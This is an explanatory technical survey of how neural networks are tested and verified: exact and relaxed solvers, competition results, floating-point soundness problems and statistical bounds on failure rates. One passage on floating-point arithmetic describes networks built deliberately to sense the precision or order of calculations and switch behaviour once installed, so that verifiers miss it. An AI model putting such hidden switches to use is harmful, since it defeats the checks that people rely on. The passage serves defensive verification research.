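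Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, reduce the computation by looking only for the largest number of pixels that anyone can change, by any amount, without changing the label. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, single-pixel changes require only 784 one-dimensional searches. Two-pixel changes require 306,936 searches, one per pair, and three-pixel changes require about 80 million, one per triple. On 5,300 images of digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, the average safe number of changes was 2.1. The single-pixel stage had already produced an estimate of 1.97, in under 0.1 seconds per image. Ruan and colleagues also describe their method as a balance, in this case between the guarantees of formal methods and the speed of searches for adversarial examples. Their guarantee covers changes to a few pixels but not, for example,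 a slight change in brightness across the whole image.

The tester also needs a valid limit on the slope, and tests cannot supply one. As *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, two inputs can refute a proposed limit if their outputs differ by more than it allows. If testing finds no such pair, the limit may still be wrong. A tester can calculate a safe limit from the weights instead. In the three-neuron network, the active neurons add 2,000, −4,000 and 2,000 to the slope, so the slope must lie between −4,000 and 4,000. The limit of 4,000 is twice the true maximum because it allows for combinations that never occur, such as the second neuron being active alone. Using it would double the number of tests for a network with one input and multiply it by $2^d$ for a network with $d$ inputs.

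Finding the exact maximum slope is about as hard as verification itself. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even approximating it within a fixed factor is NP-hard. Safe but possibly loose limits are easier to obtain. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) presents faster ways to calculate them, and the resulting limits come close to the true slope when the region of inputs is small enough. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), a later paper in the same line of work as Wicker and colleagues' grid, assumes that a slope limit exists and chooses the spacing directly, so the guarantee depends on whether that spacing is fine enough for the network's actual slope.

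### How the methods compare

The table compares the methods when they find no fault. Every entry concerns only the stated property.

| Method | What it guarantees | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A limit, at a chosen confidence, on how often faults occur under the sampled distribution | Thousands of runs in the example, and more for rarer faults | Any fault, especially a rare one |
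| Neuron coverage | Nothing about untested inputs | One run in the example | Any fault on an untested input |
| One test in each linear piece | Nothing about untested inputs | Four runs in the example, plus finding the pieces, which can grow exponentially in number | A fault that affects only part of a piece |
| Grid with a slope limit | Proof, if the limit is valid and every test passes by a wide enough margin | 2,000 runs for one input, $2000^d$ for $d$ inputs, plus calculating the limit | Nothing |
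| Interval bounds | Proof, if the bounds are tight enough | Roughly the cost of running the network a few times | Nothing when it gives a proof, but it often gives no answer |
| Exact solving | Proof | Four small calculations in the example, growing exponentially in the worst case | Nothing, if it finishes |

Coverage-guided testing is a middle path in the computation it needs, which is often more than sampling and less than exact verification, although neuron coverage can need less than either. Passing these tests does not give a stronger guarantee than sampling would. If 6,000 random samples pass, the tester can calculate how unlikely that would be if the network failed on one input in 2,000. Tests chosen for their effect on the neurons do not support this calculation, because they do not reflect how often inputs occur. They can, however, direct the search towards faults that random samples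 would rarely reach.

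## How far can exhaustive verification of neural networks go?

A verifier cannot run a network on every input in a continuous region, so it uses algebra to look for a counterexample. It writes constraints requiring that the input lies in the region, that every neuron's value is computed using the network's weights, and that the property being checked fails. If a solver finds numbers that satisfy all the constraints, they describe an input that breaks the property. If the solver shows that no such numbers exist, the property holds for every input in the region.

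Exhaustive verification now works for some neural networks with more than 100 million parameters (weights and biases), but it often fails for others a thousand times smaller. Much of the evidence comes from an annual competition between verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report its latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

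### Turning a network into constraints

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny example network with one input, two hidden neurons and an output that always equals the input:

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

Suppose the input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the property is that the output $y$ never exceeds $x$ by more than 0.1. The verifier searches for an $x$ in this range with $y - x > 0.1$. None exists, because $y$ always equals $x$, but the verifier has to establish this from the weights.

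Apart from the ReLUs, a network consists of linear equations, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out, and linear programming solves these efficiently. A ReLU adds a choice between two cases. Write $s$ for a neuron's sum and $v$ for its output, and suppose the verifier has already established that $s$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is always active and $v = s$. If $u \le 0$, it is always inactive and $v = 0$. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is uncertain, and the verifier introduces a variable $t$ that can only be 0 or 1:

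$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge s, \qquad v \le u\,t, \qquad v \le s - l(1-t)$$

With $t = 1$, the last constraint becomes $v \le s$, which together with $v \ge s$ forces $v = s$. With $t = 0$, the third becomes $v \le 0$, which forces $v = 0$. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. A problem that mixes such 0-or-1 variables with continuous ones is a mixed-integer linear program. Huang and colleagues give an equally correct version with one large constant in place of $u$ and $-l$, but its bounds are much weaker once the verifier starts to approximate.

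### The triangle relaxation

Linear programs are easy to solve and mixed-integer ones are hard in general, so verifiers first try an approximation that lets $t$ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating $t$ from the constraints leaves

$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge s, \qquad v \le \frac{u(s - l)}{u - l}$$

On a graph of $v$ against $s$, these three lines enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The true ReLU runs along its two lower edges. The triangle also contains points that no neuron can produce. Its area is $-lu/2$, so tighter bounds on $s$ shrink it and make the approximation more accurate.

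In the example, both neurons have $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. The first neuron's output can be at most $(x+1)/2$, and the second's must be at least 0 and at least $-x$. Under these constraints, the largest value of $y - x$ is 0.5, at $x = 0$, where the relaxation allows the first neuron to output 0.5. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 2. Both limits are above 0.1, so neither proves the property. The relaxation's solution is not a counterexample either, because running the network on $x = 0$ gives $y = 0$.

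### Branch and bound

To settle such cases, a verifier divides the problem and bounds each part separately:

1. Compute an upper limit on how far the output can violate the property, using a relaxation. If the limit shows that no violation is possible, this part is finished.
2. Run the network on promising inputs, such as the relaxation's solution. If one breaks the property, return it as a counterexample and stop.
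3. Otherwise, choose an uncertain neuron and make two new problems, one in which its sum is at least zero and one in which it is at most zero. The neuron is now linear in both.
4. Repeat these steps for each new problem. The property holds once every part is finished.

Splitting the first neuron of the example gives the cases $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$. When $x \ge 0$, the first neuron outputs $x$ and the second must be inactive, so $y = x$. When $x \le 0$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs $-x$, so again $y = x$. The difference is exactly zero in both cases, which completes the proof. For networks with few inputs, many tools split the range of an input instead of a neuron.

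### Why the number of cases can explode

The two uncertain neurons in the example could have needed four cases, one for each combination of active and inactive, but fixing one neuron also fixed the other, so two cases were enough. With $n$ uncertain neurons there are up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. Verification is practical only when this kind of reduction happens on a large scale.

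Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network. It is NP-complete because every other problem in NP can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network. So nobody can guarantee that an exhaustive verifier will finish quickly on every network, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

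One of the competition's benchmarks rewrites logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables in this way. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One part of the network evaluates the formula, and another raises a second output above zero unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample is a set of truth values that makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would be equally fast at finding such values, a problem known to be hard.

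The result concerns the worst case as networks grow, so it does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. Four tools solved all 100 of the benchmark's formulas within a limit of about 100 seconds per formula. Katz and colleagues likewise found that their solver could ignore many of a network's ReLUs, because the property did not depend on whether those ReLUs were active or inactive.

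The Relusplitter benchmark consists of networks rewritten to compute the same function with more neurons in an uncertain state, which makes the same property harder to prove. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in how hard they are to verify. A developer who expects to need a proof has reason to choose a design and training method that keep most neurons away from their switching points.

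### Faster methods that may answer "unknown"

Solving a linear program for every part is slow for large networks. Bound propagation avoids this by computing simple bounds on the neurons' values layer by layer. The crudest bounds are intervals. More accurate methods bound each neuron's value by a linear function of the input, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons that share the same input.

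In the example, the first neuron's output is at most $(x+1)/2$. For the second, $-\alpha x$ is a valid lower limit for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Together these give

$$y - x \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \alpha x - x \;=\; \frac{1}{2} + \left(\alpha - \frac{1}{2}\right)x$$

The right side can reach 1 when $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, but it never exceeds 0.5 when $\alpha = 1/2$. This matches the limit from the triangle relaxation without requiring a linear program. The "α" in α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, refers to adjusting values like $\alpha$ to tighten the limit. The "β" refers to including the splits from branch and bound in the same calculation. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplications, so it runs well on graphics processors.

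Other tools track the set of possible values as a geometric shape. Huang and colleagues compare three shapes that enclose the points (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The smallest box has an area of 4, their zonotope (a symmetric shape with parallel sides) has an area of 3, and the exact polygon has an area of 2. Tighter shapes give fewer inconclusive answers but require more computation at each layer.

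Without splitting, all of these methods are sound but incomplete. The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of what splitting adds, because one entry, SuperSimple, was a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples, tries linear bounds and then stops. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN did. On two large image networks it proved none, though the designers of those benchmarks had removed most of the problems that simple linear bounds could solve. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting does not account for the whole difference.

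Huang and colleagues classify verification methods by what they guarantee:

- A deterministic guarantee states whether the property holds. Branch and bound gives one if it finishes.
- A one-sided guarantee is an upper or lower limit on some quantity, such as a label's highest possible score. Bound propagation gives this kind.
- Converging bounds limit a quantity from both sides and tighten as the computation continues. Anyone who stops early still has a valid range, as with the pixel-changing method of Ruan and colleagues.
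- A statistical guarantee gives a probability that the property holds, with a stated margin of error. It is the only one of these that does not require a mathematical proof about every input.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues then verified properties of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs score four turn advisories and one advisory of no conflict.

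Reluplex, the solver developed by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then fixes these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when the fixes keep failing. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never reports this if the aircraft is close and on a collision course. They also proved local robustness around some inputs.

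These properties cover large ranges of speeds, distances and angles. Engineers could specify the right advice for such ranges because the networks have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning.

Reluplex took between seconds and days per problem, and did not finish some. The competition still uses the 45 networks and ten properties, which make 186 problems in all. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved every one, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, took less than three seconds to prove the property in each of the first 45 problems. Newer hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

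The 47 counterexamples are useful in themselves. Each is an exact input on which a prototype network breaks a stated requirement, so its developers can investigate that failure.

### What the tools can solve in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits for a benchmark normally total at most six hours, though a few benchmarks had more in 2026. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranked seven tools, with 16 benchmarks in its main track. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It solved all 1,080 problems about very small sentence classifiers and 91% of the rest.

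The table shows its results on six of the benchmarks. Where limits varied or only a total is available, the time is an average.

| Networks | Parameters | Seconds per problem | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with residual layers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provably robust | Not listed | 360 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
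| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1,200 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is the largest network, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel of the image to change, so most neurons stay either active or inactive. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but all 3,072 of their input values can change at once. They also contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The benchmark's designers made these transformers unusually shallow and narrow so that verifying them might be feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

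Other benchmarks included max pooling, sigmoid functions, and the sines and cosines in a model of an electricity grid. Tools can therefore handle many kinds of layer if the network and the region are small enough. The percentages can't be used to predict how well the tools would do on a new network, because the designers often removed easy problems and the competitors voted on which benchmarks to include.

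Training a network so that its properties can be proved helps, but usually makes it less accurate. The robust image classifiers in the table came from recent methods of this kind. Their designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The best network for small images labelled 83.5% of them correctly, and the tool proved local robustness for 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. Allowing 8 steps required a different network, which labelled only 57.2% of images correctly and was provably robust on 35.5%. A wider version of the first network labelled slightly more images correctly (85.4%), but the tool reached the time limit on 14% of its images.

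### How often the tools are wrong

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool called Agate had 955. These counts include both false proofs, which could put an unsafe network into service, and invalid counterexamples, which mostly waste an engineer's time. Agate's developer traced many of its penalties to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

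False proofs can also go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. On a different benchmark, ACT was wrong about seven of the eight false properties, so its 200 proofs need independent checking before anyone relies on them.

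Another entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if a search of sampled inputs finds no violation, a method its developer calls unsound. It reported that 115 of the ACAS Xu properties held, without an error, but was wrong twice on a benchmark of image generators. A certification authority could not tell such a tool from a sound one by its score alone.

Vibecheck came second in the competition. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months, mostly by directing an AI coding system. It solved 3,108 problems with no wrong answers, which is encouraging but covers only the competition's problems. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. An authority could then rely on a small checker, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

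### Proofs that cover very small regions

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness, so each proof covers a small region around one image. An image in the CIFAR-10 collection has 3,072 colour values. A region that allows each value to change by up to 8 steps in either direction occupies less than $10^{-3690}$ of the space of possible images. This fraction exaggerates the problem, because most of that space is noise that no camera would produce. But a new photograph, even of the same object, would almost certainly fall outside every region the developer has verified.

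The proofs therefore don't directly cover the next image the system will see. If a tool proves robustness for 66% of a random sample of test images, the developer can estimate that it would do so for about 66% of similar new images. This estimate is a statistical inference, even though it is based on proofs about individual images.

Faster solvers can check more images and somewhat larger regions, but realistic changes to a scene can be far outside those regions. In one benchmark for a camera on an indoor robot, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems. The properties covered movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much less than the camera moves in normal use.

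Some researchers cover larger changes by placing a second network in front of the one they want to verify. This generator turns a few meaningful numbers into an image. In a benchmark about an aircraft steering along a taxiway, two inputs give the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and two more represent variations in the surroundings. The verifier therefore handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools solved all 60 problems in the benchmark. The proof covers every image the generator can produce from the chosen input ranges, but the developer has to use data to check whether real cameras produce similar images.

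### Proofs about the wrong arithmetic

Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. Most use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives two examples. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations can also change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can give 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1.

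A neuron that computes such a sum can act as a hidden switch. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and behave differently in a particular environment, for example by swapping two labels. A verifier that reasons about exact arithmetic analyses only the harmless behaviour. All the verifiers they tested gave wrong results, including ones that allow for rounding in their own calculations. Those tools correctly bound what the network would compute in exact arithmetic, but the installed network computes something else. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this difference the implementation gap.

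An attacker built these networks deliberately, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch. But smaller discrepancies can matter even without a switch. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to exploit rounding errors to construct images that violate a property a verifier has reported as proved. Szász and colleagues also cite work in which changing only the order of operations changed a network's answer on some inputs. Processors that run many additions in parallel may vary the order from one run to the next. Freezing a network, as Collins did, therefore makes its outputs fully repeatable only on hardware that calculates in a fixed order.

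The same problem affected the competition, where earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. One tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a different implementation could still change the verdict in the closest cases.

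One response is to verify the program that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* provides 912 verification problems written in C and tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. The largest networks have 170,000 parameters, so this approach handles much smaller systems than the competition's leading tools. Another response is to use integer or fixed-point arithmetic on the installed system, where rounding is absent or easier to bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the rounding problem using limits on how steeply a network's output can change.

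A developer can also allow for rounding by proving a stronger property than the one required. Suppose rounding on the target computer can shift each label's score by at most $\delta$. If the verifier proves in exact arithmetic that the winning score exceeds every other score by more than $2\delta$ throughout a region, the installed network must choose the same label there. A safe $\delta$ must allow for every possible order of additions, and it grows with the size of the numbers being added. For a network with a hidden switch, which adds and subtracts numbers of about 17 million, $\delta$ would be so large that the proof would fail. For an ordinary network $\delta$ is much smaller, but requiring the extra margin still leaves some true properties unproved.

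## How much can random sampling establish?

Testers can run random tests on the installed system, so the results include the effects of rounding errors. These results give an upper limit on how often the system fails, at a stated confidence level and for the mix of inputs sampled.

### The 3/n bound

Let $p$ be the probability that the system fails on an input drawn at random from its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. If a tester draws $n$ inputs independently, the probability of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

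$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A system that fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the system is good, because that probability also depends on how likely a bad system was before the tests. Establishing the same limit at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests without a failure.

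If the tester sees $k$ failures, the limit is the $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

When $p$ is small, the solution is close to a constant divided by $n$:

| Failures seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper limit, times $n$ | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 17.0 |

Ten failures in 10,000 tests give a best estimate of 0.1% and an upper limit of 0.17%.

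The tester has to choose the acceptance rule before testing begins. Suppose a system fails on exactly 1 input in 1,000. It has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, and a 5% chance of failing at most once in 4,744. If the tester plans for 3,000 tests but extends the run to 4,744 after a single failure, the system has two chances to pass, and the probability of accepting it rises to 7.6%.

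### One failure in a billion hours

The same reasoning works for hours of operation. The probability that a system with a constant failure rate $\lambda$ runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the 95% limit on the rate is $3/T$. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the best-known target in civil aviation, fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Supporting that target by testing alone would take $3 \times 10^9$ hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

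A target this strict is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that if a system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion about testing in the same year. It also examined two methods that engineers hoped would shorten the tests. In one, developers fix each fault that a test reveals, and a "reliability growth model" extrapolates the trend so far to predict the failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$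 for a ten-hour flight after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other method was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the majority output is used. If each version fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 3 runs in $10^{12}$. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli point out that measuring the rate of joint failures directly would take as long as testing a single system to the same target. Networks that share training data could also share mistakes.

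### Three replies

Nobody certifies an aircraft on test hours alone, and tests add to the confidence that good design and development already provide. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that 1,000 hours without a failure can add very little. In their example, an engineer who wants to conclude from such a test that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours must have put that chance at 46% before the test began. Almost all the confidence therefore comes from the earlier evidence, and they doubted that any development method had a record good enough to justify that confidence.

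Another reply is to run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli showed that this helps most when the system handles few inputs in use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, then under the ten-hour target the expected testing time before the first failure is 1.14 million years for a flight control system that handles ten inputs per second, and 1.3 years for a system that handles one input per day.

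Computers have since become much faster. A network that makes one decision per second makes about $10^{13}$ decisions in $3 \times 10^9$ hours, and hardware running a million tests per second would finish that many in 125 days. But a simulator has to supply the inputs, and a program, called the oracle, has to check the outputs. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but they still doubt the test equipment and the oracle. If the simulator omits a condition that arises once in $10^8$ hours and always causes a failure, the true failure rate is at least ten times the target, and no number of simulated tests would reveal it.

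The remaining option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free demands can support that figure, and the plant then needs separate protection for when the software fails. By 2011, however, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in $10^9$ demands, which was 100 times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

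Aviation authorities set no numerical target for software errors, because the committee that wrote DO-178B judged that no available method could measure them with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this approach replaces a demanding requirement with evidence that cannot show the requirement has been met. Defenders of the standard cite the same calculations in its favour, arguing that a numerical target is of little use to an authority if nobody can show that software meets it.

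How much random sampling can establish depends heavily on the system, however. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all cases. Littlewood and Strigini likewise reject the fixed limits, such as $10^{-4}$ per demand, that other writers attribute to them. They place the limit where the developer can no longer obtain enough evidence.

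### Miles of driving

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied the bound to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 deaths would be expected, and would occupy the same fleet for 400 years.

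A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why the fleet should be so small, since 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size is already in public use, so the evidence would arrive too late for an authority that has to decide before public use begins.

Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven about as far as the smaller figure, 275 million miles. The company reports that they had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. At the 4 million miles a week it gave in an earlier update, they would have passed 275 million in July. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit them. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts deaths regardless of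 fault, so this death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* likewise reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The same mileage is ample for more frequent events. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper limit for three events is 7.8, which over 271.3 million miles gives a rate of 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for the human benchmark. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the difference, though the comparison depends on a benchmark that Waymo chose. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026, using about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis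 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

### When the operational profile shifts

The bound applies only to the profile that the tester sampled. Suppose fog appears in 0.1% of the images that a camera system meets, and the system passes 30,000 random tests. The 95% limit on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Only about 30 of those images show fog, however, and 30 passes are compatible with a failure rate in fog of up to 9.5%. If the network fails on 9.5% of foggy images and on no others, its overall failure rate depends on how much fog there is:

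| Share of images with fog | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (as tested) | 0.0095% |
| 1% | 0.095% |
| 5% | 0.475% |
| 20% | 1.9% |

A system approved based on the first row could fail 200 times as often if installed at a foggy airport, even with no mistakes in the tests or the arithmetic.

The tester can guard against this by sampling each condition separately. With 3,000 passes in fog and 30,000 in clear weather, the upper limits on the failure rate are 1 in 1,000 in fog and 1 in 10,000 in clear weather, so the overall rate is at most 1 in 1,000 whatever the share of fog. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. The number of tests needed rises with the number of conditions. The collision-avoidance example of Stefani and colleagues has 192,000 combinations, and running 3,000 tests on each would take 576 million tests.

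Crash rates vary considerably with driving conditions. The human benchmark that Waymo uses for crashes with injuries ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, and Waymo weights it by where its cars drive in each city. Clubic reports that the insurers' study found Waymo's crash rate to be 68% lower than human drivers' overall but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo also notes that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so its record provides no direct evidence about driving in snow.

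### Other assumptions behind the bound

The $n$ in the formula is the number of independent tests. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the frames come from 100 separate drives, and the network is either right or wrong throughout each drive, the tester has 100 independent tests. The limit is then 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

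The oracle also has to be right. If it misses half of the failures at random, the true limit is $6/n$. If it always misses one kind of failure, perhaps because the people labelling the images make the same mistake as the network, the tests establish nothing about that kind. False alarms waste effort, because someone has to check each one. If 1% of labels are wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail about 100 times in 10,000 tests.

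The network must stay the same during and after the tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failure would rule this out. Retraining a network can change every weight, so earlier results do not carry over automatically. Waymo assesses the readiness of each software release separately, using simulation and other evidence. Its 271.3 million miles come from successive releases, so they are more direct evidence for the company's process of developing and approving software than for the latest version.

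Developers must not use the test set to choose or improve the network. Suppose they train 20 networks that each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and try them all on the same 3,000 test inputs. Each network has a 5% chance of passing every test. If the networks fail on unrelated inputs, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the developers could submit that one with an apparently valid certificate. To allow for 20 candidates, the tester can divide the 5% risk by 20, which doubles the number of tests needed to about 6,000. This correction works only if all the candidates exist before anyone sees the results. If developers retrain after studying the failures, they need new test data.

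### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Most random tests of a good system pass and reveal little. Importance sampling draws more tests from conditions where failures are likely and then corrects for having done so. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in the operational profile and $q(x)$ is its probability in the tests, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

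where $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Return to the camera system, and suppose it fails on 5% of foggy images and on no others, so that $p$ is 0.005%. In 10,000 ordinary samples the tester has a 61% chance of seeing no failure at all. If half of the samples show fog, the tester can expect 250 failures. Each counts for only 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, because fog is 500 times as common in the tests as in use, and the estimate comes to $250 \times 0.002 / 10{,}000$, or 0.005%. Ordinary sampling would need 5 million tests to produce as many failures.

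The method gives an estimate of $p$ with a margin of error, here about 12% either way at 95% confidence. The tester has to know $\pi$ and guess correctly where failures are. If the network also fails in some condition that the tests almost never include, the estimate will probably be too low, and nothing in the results will show it. Keeping half of the samples in ordinary conditions bounds the possible underestimate, since 5,000 passes there still give an upper limit of 3 in 5,000.

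Multilevel splitting suits cases where the tester does not know where failures lie but can measure how close each test came to one. For a classifier, the margin between the score of the correct label and the highest other score can serve, with a failure when the margin falls below zero. The tester proceeds in stages:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the operational profile and keep the 100 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among these becomes the first threshold, which about one input in ten falls below.
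2. Copy the 100 inputs and alter the copies at random, rejecting changes that go back above the threshold, until there are 1,000 inputs that represent the part of the profile below it.
3. Keep the 100 smallest margins again, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

The probability of failure is the product of the fractions at each stage, so nine stages with a fraction of one in ten each give $10^{-9}$. If the inputs at each stage were independent, a total of 9,000 would estimate this probability with a standard error of about 28%, while ordinary sampling would need about 12 billion for the same accuracy. In practice, the copied inputs resemble each other, and altering them takes many extra runs of the network.

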